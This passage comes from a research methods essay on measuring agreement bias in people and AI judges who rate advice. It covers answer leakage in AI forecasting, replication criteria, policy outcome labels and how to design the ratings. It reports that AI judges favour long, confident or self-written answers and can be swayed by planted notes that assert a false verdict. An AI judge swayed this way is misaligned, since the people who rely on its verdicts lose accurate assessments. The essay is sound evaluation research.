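Removing everything the model had flagged barely changed the system's Brier score on ForecastBench, from 0.1159 to 0.1161. In a harsher check, replacing the forecast with 50% on every question with at least five flags raised the score to 0.1166. These results are reassuring about this system, though the hand-checked sample suggests that the flagging model missed about a third of the leaks.

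Leakage was much worse for another model that Alur and colleagues tried, OpenAI's OSS-120b. It appeared to get the best score of any model on their market questions, 0.1076, but 17% of its searches had leaked later information, affecting 57% of the questions. Alur and colleagues called the result a mirage. A low leakage rate for one model is therefore weak evidence that another model's rate will be low, even with the same search tools.

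The surest protection against leaked answers is to collect the advice and the ratings while the question is still open, then wait for the outcome. Alur and colleagues ran a test of this kind in August 2025. On the 64 questions that closed within days, their system scored 0.1002, about as well as the market price at 0.1111 (lower is better). Where waiting is impractical, researchers can use questions resolved after the model's training data ends and give it only documents saved before the outcome. Turning off search prevents leaks through search but can make the advice much less accurate. Without search, the same system scored 0.3609 on the 64 questions, much worse than if it had answered 50% every time.

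### How well a rater could recognise good advice

Even an ideal rater can reward correct advice only if something in the advice distinguishes it from incorrect advice. Karvetski and colleagues measured how much forecasters' written rationales differ between accurate and inaccurate forecasts, using 55,463 forecasts from a geopolitical forecasting tournament held between 2011 and 2015. GPT-4o scored each rationale for 60 patterns of reasoning, and a statistical model combined those scores into a single measure of quality.

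More accurate forecasts tended to come with rationales that matched the stated probability, cited facts, gave concrete details and considered how much time was left. Less accurate ones tended to come with extreme confidence, gut feeling, oversimplification and a one-sided search for evidence. The combined measure had a correlation of 0.19 with the accuracy of a single forecast and 0.51 with a forecaster's average accuracy over a season. The second correlation is higher because much of the luck cancels out over many questions.

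As a rough guide, if both measures followed normal distributions, a correlation of 0.19 would mean that the better-reasoned of two forecasts was more accurate about 56% of the time. The reasoning measure was more useful for identifying bad forecasts than for picking out the best. Accuracy rose sharply across the lowest-scoring third of rationales and changed little above that.

Karvetski and colleagues then compared the AI-based measure with ratings by people. In the tournament's last season, forecasters rated how useful other people's rationales were without seeing the accompanying probabilities. In a separate study, whose questions were resolved in 2025, participants rated how much each rationale helped them update their own forecasts. The table gives the correlations with accuracy.

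| | AI-based measure | Average human rating |
|---|---|---|
| Tournament, single forecasts | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| Tournament, forecasters | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 2025 study, single forecasts | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| 2025 study, forecasters | 0.46 | 0.33 |

The tournament raters put too much weight on length. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.62 with the square root of the word count, while length was almost unrelated to forecast accuracy. Tests for agreement bias should therefore keep congenial and uncongenial advice about the same length. The raters also gave almost no weight to extreme confidence, which was the strongest sign of an inaccurate forecast in the accuracy model when the other features were held constant.

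These correlations do not show that the patterns of reasoning caused the accuracy. The median rationale was also only 35 words long, and raters may learn more from a full policy memo. Still, researchers should expect accuracy to have only a small effect on how even careful raters judge a single piece of advice, and should not take that small effect as a sign of agreement bias. They can get a clearer signal by having raters judge an adviser on a series of forecasts.

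The tournament raters had already made forecasts on the same questions. Researchers could therefore use such records to test directly for agreement bias, by comparing each rating with the rater's own forecast and with the outcome.

### AI forecasts as a supply of advice

Researchers can also have AI models write the advice. On some sets of questions, these models now forecast about as accurately as professionals. In Metaculus's FutureEval tournaments, AI bots and professional forecasters answer the same questions, and the bots cannot see the professionals' forecasts. In the second quarter of 2025, a team of the best bots trailed a team of ten professionals by 20 points per question. By spring 2026 the gap was 1.25 points. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that it had fallen to 0.26 points, too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935).

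The choice of bot still matters. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot in the summer, and a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points.

A second comparison had a similar result. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. However, the institute had last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison relies on extrapolation. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the claim in *Not So Fast*. It says that AI models have not matched superforecasters in its client work, but concedes that its sample is small. It also points out that the Metaculus questions are all short-term,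 which limits what they can show about long-range advice.

Another drawback of AI advice is hedging. Alur and colleagues found that AI models hedge their forecasts, for example giving 60% where the evidence supports 85%. A forecast of 55% gives raters little to agree or disagree with, so a researcher needs advice that clearly favours one answer. Metaculus instructs its own bots to describe one scenario that leads to a yes and one that leads to a no before stating a probability. A researcher could have a model expand each scenario into a memo of the same length, giving every rater one memo to agree with and one to disagree with.

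## Choosing replicated findings and settled policy outcomes

Forecasting questions are mostly about what will happen, but policy advice usually also includes claims about cause and effect, such as that a charge reduces traffic. To test how raters judge these claims, researchers can use published findings that other scientists have tried to replicate, or policies with measured effects.

### What SCORE found

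A replication tests a published claim again with new data. One adviser can argue that the claim will hold up and another that it will not, and the replication result serves as the known answer. The largest recent set comes from SCORE, a programme funded by the US military research agency DARPA to test how far published research can be trusted. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reports replications of 274 claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018 in fields ranging from economics to psychology.

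Replications found a statistically significant effect in the original direction for 151 claims (55.1%) and in the opposite direction for another 24 (8.8%). An effect counted as significant if it would arise by chance less than 5% of the time when there was no real effect. Most of the remaining claims showed no significant effect. When Tyner and colleagues weighted each paper equally, regardless of how many of its claims they tested, the success rate was 49.3%.

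A replication rate near one half suits a test of agreement bias, because a rater cannot do well by expecting the same answer every time. But the rate depends heavily on what counts as a successful replication. When Tyner and colleagues applied thirteen criteria, the share of papers that passed ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%.

### Why the criteria disagree

A hypothetical finding with the median figures from SCORE would have a correlation of 0.25 among 206 people in the original study and 0.10 among 545 in the replication. The table applies five of the thirteen criteria to this finding. A 95% confidence interval is roughly the range of effects that fits a study's data after allowing for chance.

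| Criterion | Imaginary finding | SCORE papers that passed |
|---|---|---|
| The original and replication data together show a significant effect | Passes (p < 0.001) | 75% |
| The replication's effect is in the range the original predicts for a new study of that size | Just passes (0.10 is in 0.09 to 0.39) | 51% |
| The replication's effect is significant and in the original direction | Passes (p = 0.02) | 49% |
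| The replication's effect is in the original's confidence interval | Fails (0.10 is not in 0.12 to 0.37) | 39% |
| The original effect is in the replication's confidence interval | Fails (0.25 is not in 0.02 to 0.18) | 29% |

The results differ because the criteria test different things. This effect probably exists but is probably much smaller than the original study suggested. Pooling the data is lenient because every original result was positive and so already counts in the claim's favour. The confidence-interval criteria are strict, and a replication fails them if its effect is either much larger or much smaller than the original. Sample size also matters, since the same correlation of 0.10 among only 300 people would not have been significant (p = 0.08).

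A researcher can remove the ambiguity by naming the criterion in the question, as in "Will the replication find a significant effect in the original direction?" Raters may still think about whether the claim is true. One adviser could say that the effect is real and another that the original study greatly exaggerated it, and both would have a good case. Labelling either adviser wrong could make a sensible rater look biased.

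### Keeping only the clear cases

A stricter approach is to keep a finding only when several criteria give the same result. A researcher could use the significance criterion and the two confidence-interval criteria, label a finding "replicated" if it passes all three and "failed" if it fails all three, and discard the rest.

Errington, Mathur and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology*, counted how often these three criteria agreed in laboratory research on cancer. Of 97 positive effects, 13 passed all three, 40 failed all three and 44 had mixed results. Keeping only the effects on which all three criteria agreed would therefore discard 45% of them. It would also leave about three failures for every success, so a researcher who wanted equal numbers of each would have only 26 effects. Requiring all thirteen SCORE criteria to agree would discard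 at least 46% of papers, since at most 28.6% could pass every criterion and at most 25.2% could fail every one.

A looser rule discards far fewer findings. It labels a finding "replicated" if the replication is significant in the original direction, and "failed" if the replication does not meet that test and its confidence interval excludes the original effect. In the cancer data, this gives 42 successes and 51 failures and discards only four effects. The rule suits advice about whether an effect exists but not advice about how large it is.

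Some of those replications may have failed because a real effect was too small to detect. The median SCORE replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original one, but a replication with 545 people would detect a true correlation of 0.10 only about 65% of the time. Tyner and colleagues warn that one failed replication does not show that the original claim was wrong, and that a successful one does not show it was right, because the original study and the replication may share a flaw. The gold label should therefore record what the replication found, and the advice should be about that result.

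### How well people predict replications

How much of an agreement gap is justified depends on how often raters are right about which claims will hold up.

Summaries of the SCORE evidence differ on how accurately people predicted replication. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers* (Mody and colleagues, 2026) compared two methods on 37 replications. Replication Markets used prediction markets and had a median accuracy of 73% (range 68–76%). In repliCATS, groups discussed each claim before the researchers combined the participants' forecasts, and median accuracy was 68% (range 59–78%).

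The Center for Open Science, the non-profit that coordinated the replications, reports higher accuracy in its summary, *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). Using the best-performing metric for each method, it gives 76% for repliCATS and 78% for Replication Markets. These figures match the upper ends of the two ranges, but each is assigned to the other method. The New York Times (2026) reported that experts were right about three-quarters of the time on 132 replications, so it may have drawn on a larger analysis.

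The medians are safer, because picking the best metric after seeing the results makes the forecasters look more accurate than they are. The differences hardly matter, because with 37 outcomes, chance alone could move an accuracy of 70% by about 15 percentage points in either direction.

*Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences* (Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reports a less encouraging result, a median correlation of only 0.23 between predictions and replication results. But the predictions included some made by machines, and the correlations ranged from −0.10 to 0.47. Mody and colleagues compared claims that replicated with claims that failed, and found that the claim that replicated had received the higher forecast in about 76% of pairs. This is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.45, near the top of that range, if forecasts follow normal distributions and half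 the claims replicate.

None of these summaries gives a Brier score for the human forecasts, but a smaller project does. Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026), in *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, asked people to forecast replications of well-known psychology experiments. The market scored 0.22 and the average survey forecast 0.24, compared with 0.25 for always saying 50%. Always saying 57%, the share of experiments that did replicate, would also have scored about 0.24. Both methods got 18 of the 28 outcomes right (64%), and both were too optimistic, with the market predicting a 70% success rate and the survey 65%.

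These results suggest that informed people are right about whether findings replicate roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the time, which leaves plenty of wrong answers for the decisive comparison.

Raters can also predict fairly well which findings replicated without knowing the subject, by looking at the original p-values. Chandrashekar and colleagues cite pooled data from earlier projects in which 74% of findings with an original p-value below 0.005 replicated, compared with 28% of those with weaker evidence. Researchers should therefore check that the findings one group of raters would welcome do not tend to have smaller p-values than the others.

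### How well algorithms predict replications

SCORE also funded three AI systems, which did worse than people. Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026) report in *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* that the systems could not distinguish claims that replicated from claims that did not. The systems' designers had few replication results to work with and built them to predict experts' judgements.

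The Center for Open Science then ran a public competition in three rounds. The table shows how many teams beat the 0.25 baseline with their best set of forecasts. It also compares the replication rates of the 20% of claims that the teams rated most likely to replicate and the 20% they rated least likely.

| Round | Claims scored | Teams that beat 0.25 | Difference in replication rate |
|---|---|---|---|
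| 1 | 132 from SCORE | 0 of 10 | 4 points |
| 2 | 130 from SCORE | 15 of 15 | 45 points |
| 3 | 41 on health behaviour | 8 of 15 | 32 points |

The Center for Open Science reports in *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (2025) that a team would have done better in the first round by answering 50% every time. The organisers then released the first round's outcomes for training, and every team beat that baseline in the second round. In the third round, the claims came from another project and 46% replicated, fewer than in the earlier rounds. The Center for Open Science found that the teams' most confident forecasts were very inaccurate.

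The Predicting Replicability Challenge shows that algorithms can predict replications to some extent, although it was fair to say that the original SCORE systems could not. Algorithms may still lose accuracy on a new kind of research. In its *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 2 Results*, the Center for Open Science set a Brier score consistently below 0.20 as the standard for practical use. Until models meet this standard, a researcher should not use their forecasts as gold labels for claims that nobody has replicated.

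### Positive findings and famous failures

SCORE's teams replicated only positive findings, such as claims that two things are related, so advice that a claim will fail is always sceptical. A rater who distrusts social science will expect most claims to fail, so she will already agree with nearly all the sceptical memos. Her agreement gap could then reflect her general attitude to research more than her beliefs about particular claims.

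One remedy is to choose some findings that supporters of, say, generous welfare benefits would welcome and some that opponents would. Another is to add studies that originally found no effect. Errington and colleagues retested 15 such results, and 11 again showed no significant effect.

Many replicated claims are also too obscure for raters to have a view on. One claim in the competition was that people who expect to have children are less likely to enrol in a four-year college course. Few raters would dispute another claim, that conflict between goals makes people feel pressed for time.

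Many raters already know which famous findings failed to replicate. The original studies that Chandrashekar and colleagues chose had a median of 1,039 citations. After raters have scored the advice, researchers can ask them whether they had heard of the replication, and drop every question where they had.

AI raters need a stricter check because they may have learned the SCORE results from text published after April 2026. The *repliCATS-SCORE* data set contains predictions that people made from 2019 to 2022, before the results came out.

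### What would have happened otherwise

In the earlier example, traffic fell by 15% after the city introduced its charge, and the memo counted as correct on the assumption that traffic would otherwise have stayed the same. Suppose traffic also fell by 9% in similar cities without a charge, perhaps because fuel became more expensive. The charge then seems to have cut traffic by only about 7%. The memo had forecast a cut of at least 10%, so it was wrong, and the official who gave it 3 out of 10 no longer looks unfair.

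People can accept every published figure and still disagree about whether a policy failed, because nobody can observe the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the policy. Supporters can argue that things would have been worse without it, and opponents can credit any improvement to something else.

The table ranks four labels for advice about a policy's effects by how well they deal with this problem, from strongest to weakest.

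| Label | What supports it | What people can still dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | Chance decides who gets the policy, so the groups differ otherwise only by luck | Whether the result would hold elsewhere or on a larger scale |
| Strong natural experiment | Something outside people's control, such as a cut-off date, decides who gets the policy | Whether the groups were comparable, and how to analyse the data |
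| Measurable quantity stated in advance | A published figure gives a clear answer | Whether the policy caused the change |
| Expert consensus | Experts can weigh many kinds of evidence | Whether the experts share a bias |

The order changes if the advice only forecasts a number, such as a traffic count, because the actual count is then the best possible label.

The choice of analysis needs particular care in natural experiments. In another part of SCORE, at least five independent analysts reanalysed the data from each of 100 papers. According to the Center for Open Science, 74% of the reanalyses reached the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite. A researcher should prefer cases where several teams reached the same answer, or where the team published its analysis plan before seeing the data.

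Expert consensus ranks last because, like a market price, it consists of other people's opinions. It is more persuasive when it includes experts who had expected the opposite result.

### A disputed policy rewritten

"Does a guaranteed income work?" has no agreed answer, partly because some people care most about whether recipients are better off in well-being and others about whether recipients keep working. A trial can settle a more specific question, such as "In a randomised US trial that pays people $1,000 a month for three years, will recipients report significantly higher well-being than the control group in the second year?"

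The answer is no. Vivalt (2025), one of the economists who ran such a trial, reported that well-being rose significantly in the first year but the groups did not differ significantly after that. She also reported some negative effects on how much people worked and on their income apart from the payments.

Which side is right depends on the year chosen. A question about the first year would have favoured supporters of the policy, while the question about the second year favours sceptics. Researchers should therefore choose the year before seeing the results, or ask about both.

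The rewriting also leaves out much of what people disagree about. A three-year trial cannot show what would happen if everyone received the money permanently and paid the taxes to fund it. It also cannot determine how much extra well-being would justify a given fall in work, or whether working less is bad, since some people may put the time to good use. So a rater can be wrong about well-being in the second year and still have a sensible view of the policy.

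### Forecasts of trial results

Researchers can take some of these questions from the Social Science Prediction Platform, a website where research teams collect forecasts of their results before announcing them. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) reports that the platform received 53,298 forecasts on the 100 projects posted between 2020 and 2024, and that results are available for 66 of those projects. Researchers also used the platform to collect forecasts for the guaranteed-income trial. Postings have a closing date, which helps researchers check that the forecasts came before the results.

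DellaVigna and Vivalt found that forecasters overestimated effects on average, although the average forecast was a good guide to which effects would be larger. If researchers turn these forecasts into yes-or-no questions by asking whether each effect will exceed the median forecast, raters should split about evenly, but the correct answer will tend to be no. Advisers who predict small effects would then be right too often. Including some questions with lower thresholds would help balance the answers.

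They also found that expertise in a field did not make forecasts more accurate, and that more confident forecasters tended to be less accurate. If raters resemble these forecasters, the most confident ones may be the least justified in favouring advice they agree with.

AI models could supply advice on such questions. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* reports a correlation of 0.90 between models' predictions and the results of unpublished studies, which could not have been in the training data. Algorithms have done far worse at predicting replications, possibly because it is harder to spot which published claims are false than to tell which treatments have larger effects.

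### When raters reject the label

People do not always accept a new result, even from a careful study. The New York Times describes a dispute over Monte Verde, a site in Chile that archaeologists had dated to about 14,500 years ago. In March 2026 an independent team concluded that people lived there between 4,200 and 8,200 years ago, but the original researchers rejected the new dates.

Some objections are reasonable. Tyner and colleagues give the example of a 2009 study of US political behaviour that used Barack Obama in its materials. A replication today could use Obama again, the current president, or the leader of the participants' own country. The right choice depends on why Obama mattered to the original result.

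Raters may object more often when a label contradicts their views. The students in the death-penalty experiment rated the study whose result they disliked lower, and raters could discount a label that rests on a single study in the same way.

Discarding questions because raters dispute the answers is therefore risky. Suppose a rater is right on 70 questions and wrong on 30. After learning the answers, she disputes 3 of the 70 and 12 of the 30. Discarding the disputed questions would remove about 4% of the questions she got right but 40% of those she got wrong, which are needed for the decisive comparison, so she would probably look fairer than she is.

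Researchers do better to settle objections before anyone sees the answer. Raters can read each question and its criterion and say whether they would accept the result either way. The researcher can then drop any question whose criterion they reject. Similarly, SCORE's teams sent each replication plan to independent reviewers and to an original author willing to comment, and registered the plan before doing the study.

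After the ratings, researchers can reveal the answers and ask each rater whether she accepts them, while keeping every question in the main analysis. If a rater approved the criteria beforehand but now rejects mainly the answers that contradict her views, that is further evidence of bias.

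## Setting up the ratings

Raters say what they believe about each question in one session, then rate advice on those questions in a second session. The steps below are meant to ensure that the advice a rater agrees with differs in no other way from the advice they disagree with.

### Step 1: Record beliefs before showing advice

For each question, the rater moves a slider between "definitely no" and "definitely yes". The side of the midpoint she chooses determines which memos match her view, and her distance from the midpoint helps the researcher work out how much of the agreement gap is justified.

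Researchers have to record raters' beliefs before showing them advice, because advice changes those beliefs. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, asked 106 people 48 questions on law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. Participants gave a probability, saw GPT-4's answer, and gave a new probability. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave a final one. Their confidence in the AI's answer kept rising after the research, even when that answer was wrong. Researchers who asked for beliefs only at the end of such a session would mistake errors picked up from the adviser for prior beliefs, and would count the incorrect advice as advice that people already agreed with.

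Asking people later what they used to think is no substitute for asking them beforehand. In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, participants' memories of their expectations shifted 7.2 points towards the outcome they had since learned.

A gap of a week or two between sessions also helps, because a rater who has just given her own answer may rate memos to look consistent with it. Deans-Browne and Singmann found that it did not seem to matter whether people stated their beliefs before or after rating, so a single session is acceptable if many raters would otherwise drop out.

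Raters may change their minds between the two sessions. To measure how often this happens, the researcher can repeat some belief questions in the second session, choosing ones whose memos the rater will not see. If a tenth of the beliefs have switched sides, about a tenth of the memos have the wrong label, and a true agreement gap of 3 points will look like 2.4 (0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 3).

### Step 2: Recruit raters on both sides

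If everyone who rates the memos on the city's charge supports it, high ratings for a well-written memo in favour will look like evidence of bias. If the raters include both supporters and opponents, only some of them will already agree with that memo.

Suppose every rater gives the memo in favour of the charge 2 extra points because it is better written. Supporters also mark generously, adding 1 point to every memo. Supporters and opponents both add 1 point to the memo they agree with.

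| | Memo saying the charge will work | Memo saying it will fail | Congenial minus uncongenial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Opponents | 6 | 5 | −1 |

Supporters alone would seem to prefer advice they agree with three times as strongly as they really do, and opponents alone would seem to prefer advice they disagree with. Averaging the two differences gives the correct value, 1. The researcher has to average within each group first, because pooling 80 supporters with 20 opponents would give 2.2.

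This method gives the average effect of agreement but cannot show which side is more biased. The differences of 3 and −1 could also arise if the memos were equally well written and only the supporters favoured their own side. Ratings from people with no view on the charge can help settle this, because they show the quality of the writing.

The two sides should also be similar in other ways. If most of the opponents are transport engineers, they may catch mistakes that the supporters miss, so the researcher should ask about expertise and compare the groups. It also helps to use questions on several topics, so that the same people are not always on the same side.

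### Step 3: Match the memos

Averaging over both sides removes the effect of better writing only if both groups of raters respond to it equally, so it is safer to make the memos alike from the start. One writer or AI model can produce both from the same outline, matching their length, tone, number of reasons and confidence while giving opposite answers.

Matching answers in length and style is especially important for automated judges. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites evidence that they favour longer answers more than people do. *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025) warns that they may also reward unnecessary detail, an agreeable tone and references to experts, even invented ones. According to *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), an answer that claims to be "definitely" right may outscore a more accurate one that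 admits some doubt.

The memos should match only in presentation. If the researcher also makes the evidence equally strong, even an excellent rater cannot tell which memo is correct, so the accuracy effect will be close to zero for every rater. Each memo should make the best honest case from what was known at the time, without invented facts.

People with no view on the questions can check the memos by rating each one's clarity, confidence and apparent effort. If they consistently prefer the memos for one side, those memos need rewriting. If they cannot pick out the correct memos more often than chance, the memos probably contain too little useful evidence. The researcher could still use them to measure the agreement gap, but would learn little about how well raters recognise good advice.

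### Step 4: Balance correct and incorrect advice

Congenial advice should be correct about half the time, so that all four cells (congenial or uncongenial, correct or incorrect) contain enough ratings. Suppose a rater reads both memos on each of 20 questions. If her beliefs are right on 16 of them, the decisive comparison, between incorrect congenial memos and correct uncongenial ones, has only four memos on each side. If her beliefs are right on 10, it has ten on each side, and its random error is more than a third smaller.

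Equal numbers of raters on each side produce this balance for the group as a whole, because half of them expected the right answer. Individual raters may still be right much more or less than half the time. Giving each rater extra questions that she got wrong could bring her closer to half, but it would make sensible raters look biased, for the same reason as in the forecaster's dilemma. It is better to choose questions that split people evenly and to tell raters about the split, which gives them a reason to be less confident. The researcher should also keep each rater's beliefs on the omitted questions as a record of her usual accuracy.

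The correct answers need balancing too. If most of them are "no", a rater who habitually expects nothing to change will look well informed. Recchia and colleagues made option A correct exactly half the time, both on the questions the AI got right and on those it got wrong.

Using equal amounts of right and wrong advice makes the test less realistic. Real advisers are often right more than half the time, and raters who know this may defer to them. Recchia and colleagues wanted to study that deference, so they used an adviser that was right 75% of the time and told participants that it was correct "most of the time, but not all of the time".

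Counting the memos in each cell before analysing any ratings will show whether the balancing has worked.

### Step 5: Hide the outcome and the adviser

Raters should not see who wrote a memo, because the name may affect their ratings. In *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022) gave two groups identical advice. One group thought it came from people and the other thought it came from an AI, and both read that their source was 80% accurate. When the task was to identify cities, periods of art or people's income levels, participants changed their answers more often if they thought the advice came from an AI. When the task was to spot sarcasm, which most of them thought people did better, they changed their answers more often if they thought the advice came from people. If a memo on the charge carried the name of a motorists' group, supporters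 and opponents of the charge might trust it differently whatever it said.

Automated judges tend to favour their own writing, so a model other than the judge should write the memos. Judges may also respond differently to a famous model's name than to an alias.

Raters should get no feedback until the end, since feedback would teach them how far to trust the adviser. After the last rating, the researcher asks whether they already knew any of the outcomes and, if so, what happened. Asking earlier would hint that the answers were available. A rater who claims to have known an outcome but gets it wrong did not know it. If many first-session answers to a question are at 99% or 100%, and nearly all of those are correct, that suggests the answer was already well known. AI raters also need the checks for answer leakage described earlier.

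### What happens when raters know the outcome

Hindsight bias is the tendency to think an outcome was more predictable than it was. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003, a reprint of a 1975 paper), students read a short account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Those who were not told how it ended gave a British victory a probability of 33.8%. Those who were told that the British had won, and were asked how likely this had been, gave it 57.2%. Across 24 such comparisons, many of them using false outcomes, being told an outcome raised its estimated probability by an average of 10.8 percentage points. In a second experiment, other students were told to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, and the average rise was still 9.2 points.

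Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, part of a database of replications, lists one success, with 890 participants, and two failures. One of the failures, *Hindsight Bias* (2025), studied 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference. People can sometimes set an outcome aside. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, participants who knew an outcome put its probability at 59%, then lowered this to 49% when asked to judge without hindsight. A related effect, in which people who learn an experiment's result find it less surprising, matters for questions about replicated findings. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* lists a successful replication of this effect with 608 people.

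Outcome bias is the tendency to think better of a decision because it turned out well, even when the odds were known. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 students to judge medical decisions, such as going ahead with heart surgery that kills 8% of patients. The students knew the same odds as the person making the decision. On a scale from −3 to 3, they rated decisions 0.70 points higher on average when the treatment succeeded than when it failed.

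*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart-surgery case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one outcome. The average rating was 1.78 after success and 0.68 after failure. The few participants who said that outcomes should not count showed the same bias, with average ratings of 1.71 and 0.96. The effect may not extend to every kind of judgement, since *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)* did not confirm an earlier finding that chance outcomes affect how ethical a decision seems.

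Both biases favour advice that turned out to be correct, so they can hide the effect of agreement. Suppose a rater who does not know the outcomes has an accuracy effect of 1 point and an agreement gap of 3, which makes the decisive comparison −2. If learning the outcomes leads her to add 2 points to correct memos and take 2 from incorrect ones, her accuracy effect rises to 5 and the comparison becomes +2. She now appears to care more about correctness than agreement, although she still favours advice she agrees with by 3 points.

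Some of that change may be reasonable. Baron and Hershey point out that a good outcome can be evidence that the person knew something the judge did not. Hiding the outcome is still closer to real evaluation.

### Choosing a response format

Researchers can ask raters to score a memo, choose between two memos, or say whether they would act on the advice.

| Format | Example | Main advantage | Main problem |
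|---|---|---|---|
| Approval score | "How good is this memo, from 0 to 10?" | Gives a separate rating for each cell | Raters may score style or usefulness |
| Choice between two memos | "Which memo is better?" | Resembles the way companies collect preference data | Does not show whether the winner was good or the loser was bad |
| Willingness to act or bet | "Would you rather win $10 if this memo is right, or have a 60% chance of winning $10?" | Shows how far the rater would rely on the advice | Depends heavily on what the rater already believed |

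If a rater chooses between two opposing memos, the researcher can compare how often she picks the correct one when she had expected that answer and when she had not. If she picks it 85% of the time in the first case and 45% in the second, her choices depend strongly on agreement. But the researcher cannot tell from this whether she overrates memos she agrees with or underrates the ones she disagrees with.

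A bet is the clearest measure of what a rater thinks will happen, but it doesn't reliably show her opinion of the memo. An official who was 90% sure that the charge would fail should usually bet against a memo saying it will work, however well argued the memo is. So it is worth asking raters separately about the quality of the reasoning and the probability that the conclusion is correct.

Studies of advice often measure willingness to act by how far people move towards the advice:

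weight of advice = (second answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Someone who moves from 30% to 50% after reading advice of 80% has a weight of 0.4. This measure works badly for congenial advice, because the rater often starts close to it. If she starts at 78% and moves to 82%, her weight is 2, although she has barely changed her mind. If she starts at 80%, the formula divides by zero.

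Automated judges may also favour a memo for its position in a pair, so the researcher can show each pair in both orders. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) avoided the problem by having the judge score each response in a separate prompt. However, *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* says that automated judges are better at comparing two outputs than at giving absolute scores. Using both formats on the same memos would show whether the result depends on the format.

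### Paying for accuracy

With resolved questions, researchers can pay raters for being right. This gives raters a reason to read carefully, and they could earn less if they praise a memo merely to support their own side.

Some payment rules reward raters for exaggerating their confidence. Suppose a rater thinks a memo has a 70% chance of being right, and her bonus is proportional to the probability she gave to whatever turned out to be true. If she reports 70%, she can expect 58% of the maximum bonus (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), but if she reports 100%, she can expect 70%. A bonus based on the Brier score avoids this, because her expected score is best when she reports what she really thinks. No such rule exists for an approval score, since no event can show whether a memo deserved 6 or 8 out of 10.

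Most people who rate advice are not paid for accuracy, so paying raters in a test may make them look fairer than they usually are. The researcher can pay a randomly chosen half of the raters for accuracy. If the gap is smaller in the paid group, some of the gap in the unpaid group probably came from carelessness or loyalty to a side. It is harder to attribute a gap that remains in the paid group, like the one in Thaler's experiment, to these causes.

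Payment also tempts people to look up the answers. Recchia and colleagues reworded their questions so that participants could not find the answers by searching for the exact text. Researchers should pay bonuses only after the last rating, because an earlier payment would reveal which judgements were right.

### Assigned and unprompted beliefs in automated judges

A researcher can give an automated judge a belief by telling it to act as an opponent of the charge, or by adding a note that an expert expects the charge to fail. The researcher can also ask the judge the question without any such prompt and treat its answer as its belief.

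Assigning beliefs makes it easy to test the same judge with each opposing belief. The researcher can assign them at random, so that they are unrelated to how hard the question is. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, used a version of this method on judges that checked whether AI agents had completed their tasks. They ran each judge three times without a note and took the majority verdict, then ran it three more times with a note asserting the opposite verdict. False notes overturned some correct verdicts, and notes had more effect when they sounded certain or were attributed to an expert.

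Assigning a belief to the judge mainly tests how it responds to its prompt. A model told to oppose the charge may be following instructions when it gives a memo in favour a lower rating, and an expert's opinion would deserve some weight if it were genuine. *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (2026) found that giving models a partisan role made their endorsements of political messages more polarised. This does not show that the models would favour either side without the role.

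Testing the beliefs a model holds without prompting comes closer to testing a human rater's prior beliefs. The researcher asks the model the question several times, each time in a new conversation without the memos, and drops the question if the model keeps changing its answer. The model then rates each memo in its own new conversation, so that it cannot see its earlier answers. These separate conversations replace the gap between sessions that is used with human raters.

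In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested whether model judges' own beliefs affect how they mark factual answers. They first asked each judge the question to find out what it believed, then gave it an answer to mark and a reference answer to mark it against. Some of the references were deliberately false. The judge only had to check whether the two answers matched, so its own belief should have made no difference. Judges often rejected matching answers when the reference contradicted what they believed. This error almost disappeared when the false reference was the judge's own wrong answer, which suggests that the judges could do the task but their beliefs interfered.

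Finding judges on both sides of a question is difficult when the study relies on their unprompted beliefs. A capable model may get few of the questions wrong, and other models often make the same mistakes. The questions it gets wrong may also be harder, which could make the correct memos harder to recognise. Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing how models that disagree with one another rate the same memo.

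The choice between the two methods depends on how people will use the judge. If its prompt will include a user's opinion or an earlier reviewer's verdict, assigning it beliefs is the relevant test. If the prompt will contain only the question and the advice, the researcher needs to know how the judge rates advice that contradicts its own unprompted answer.

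## Computing the bias and ruling out other explanations

Once the raters have finished, the researcher sorts their ratings into the four cells and compares the averages. The table shows invented data in which raters approved or rejected each memo and their beliefs were right half the time.

| | Congenial advice | Uncongenial advice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
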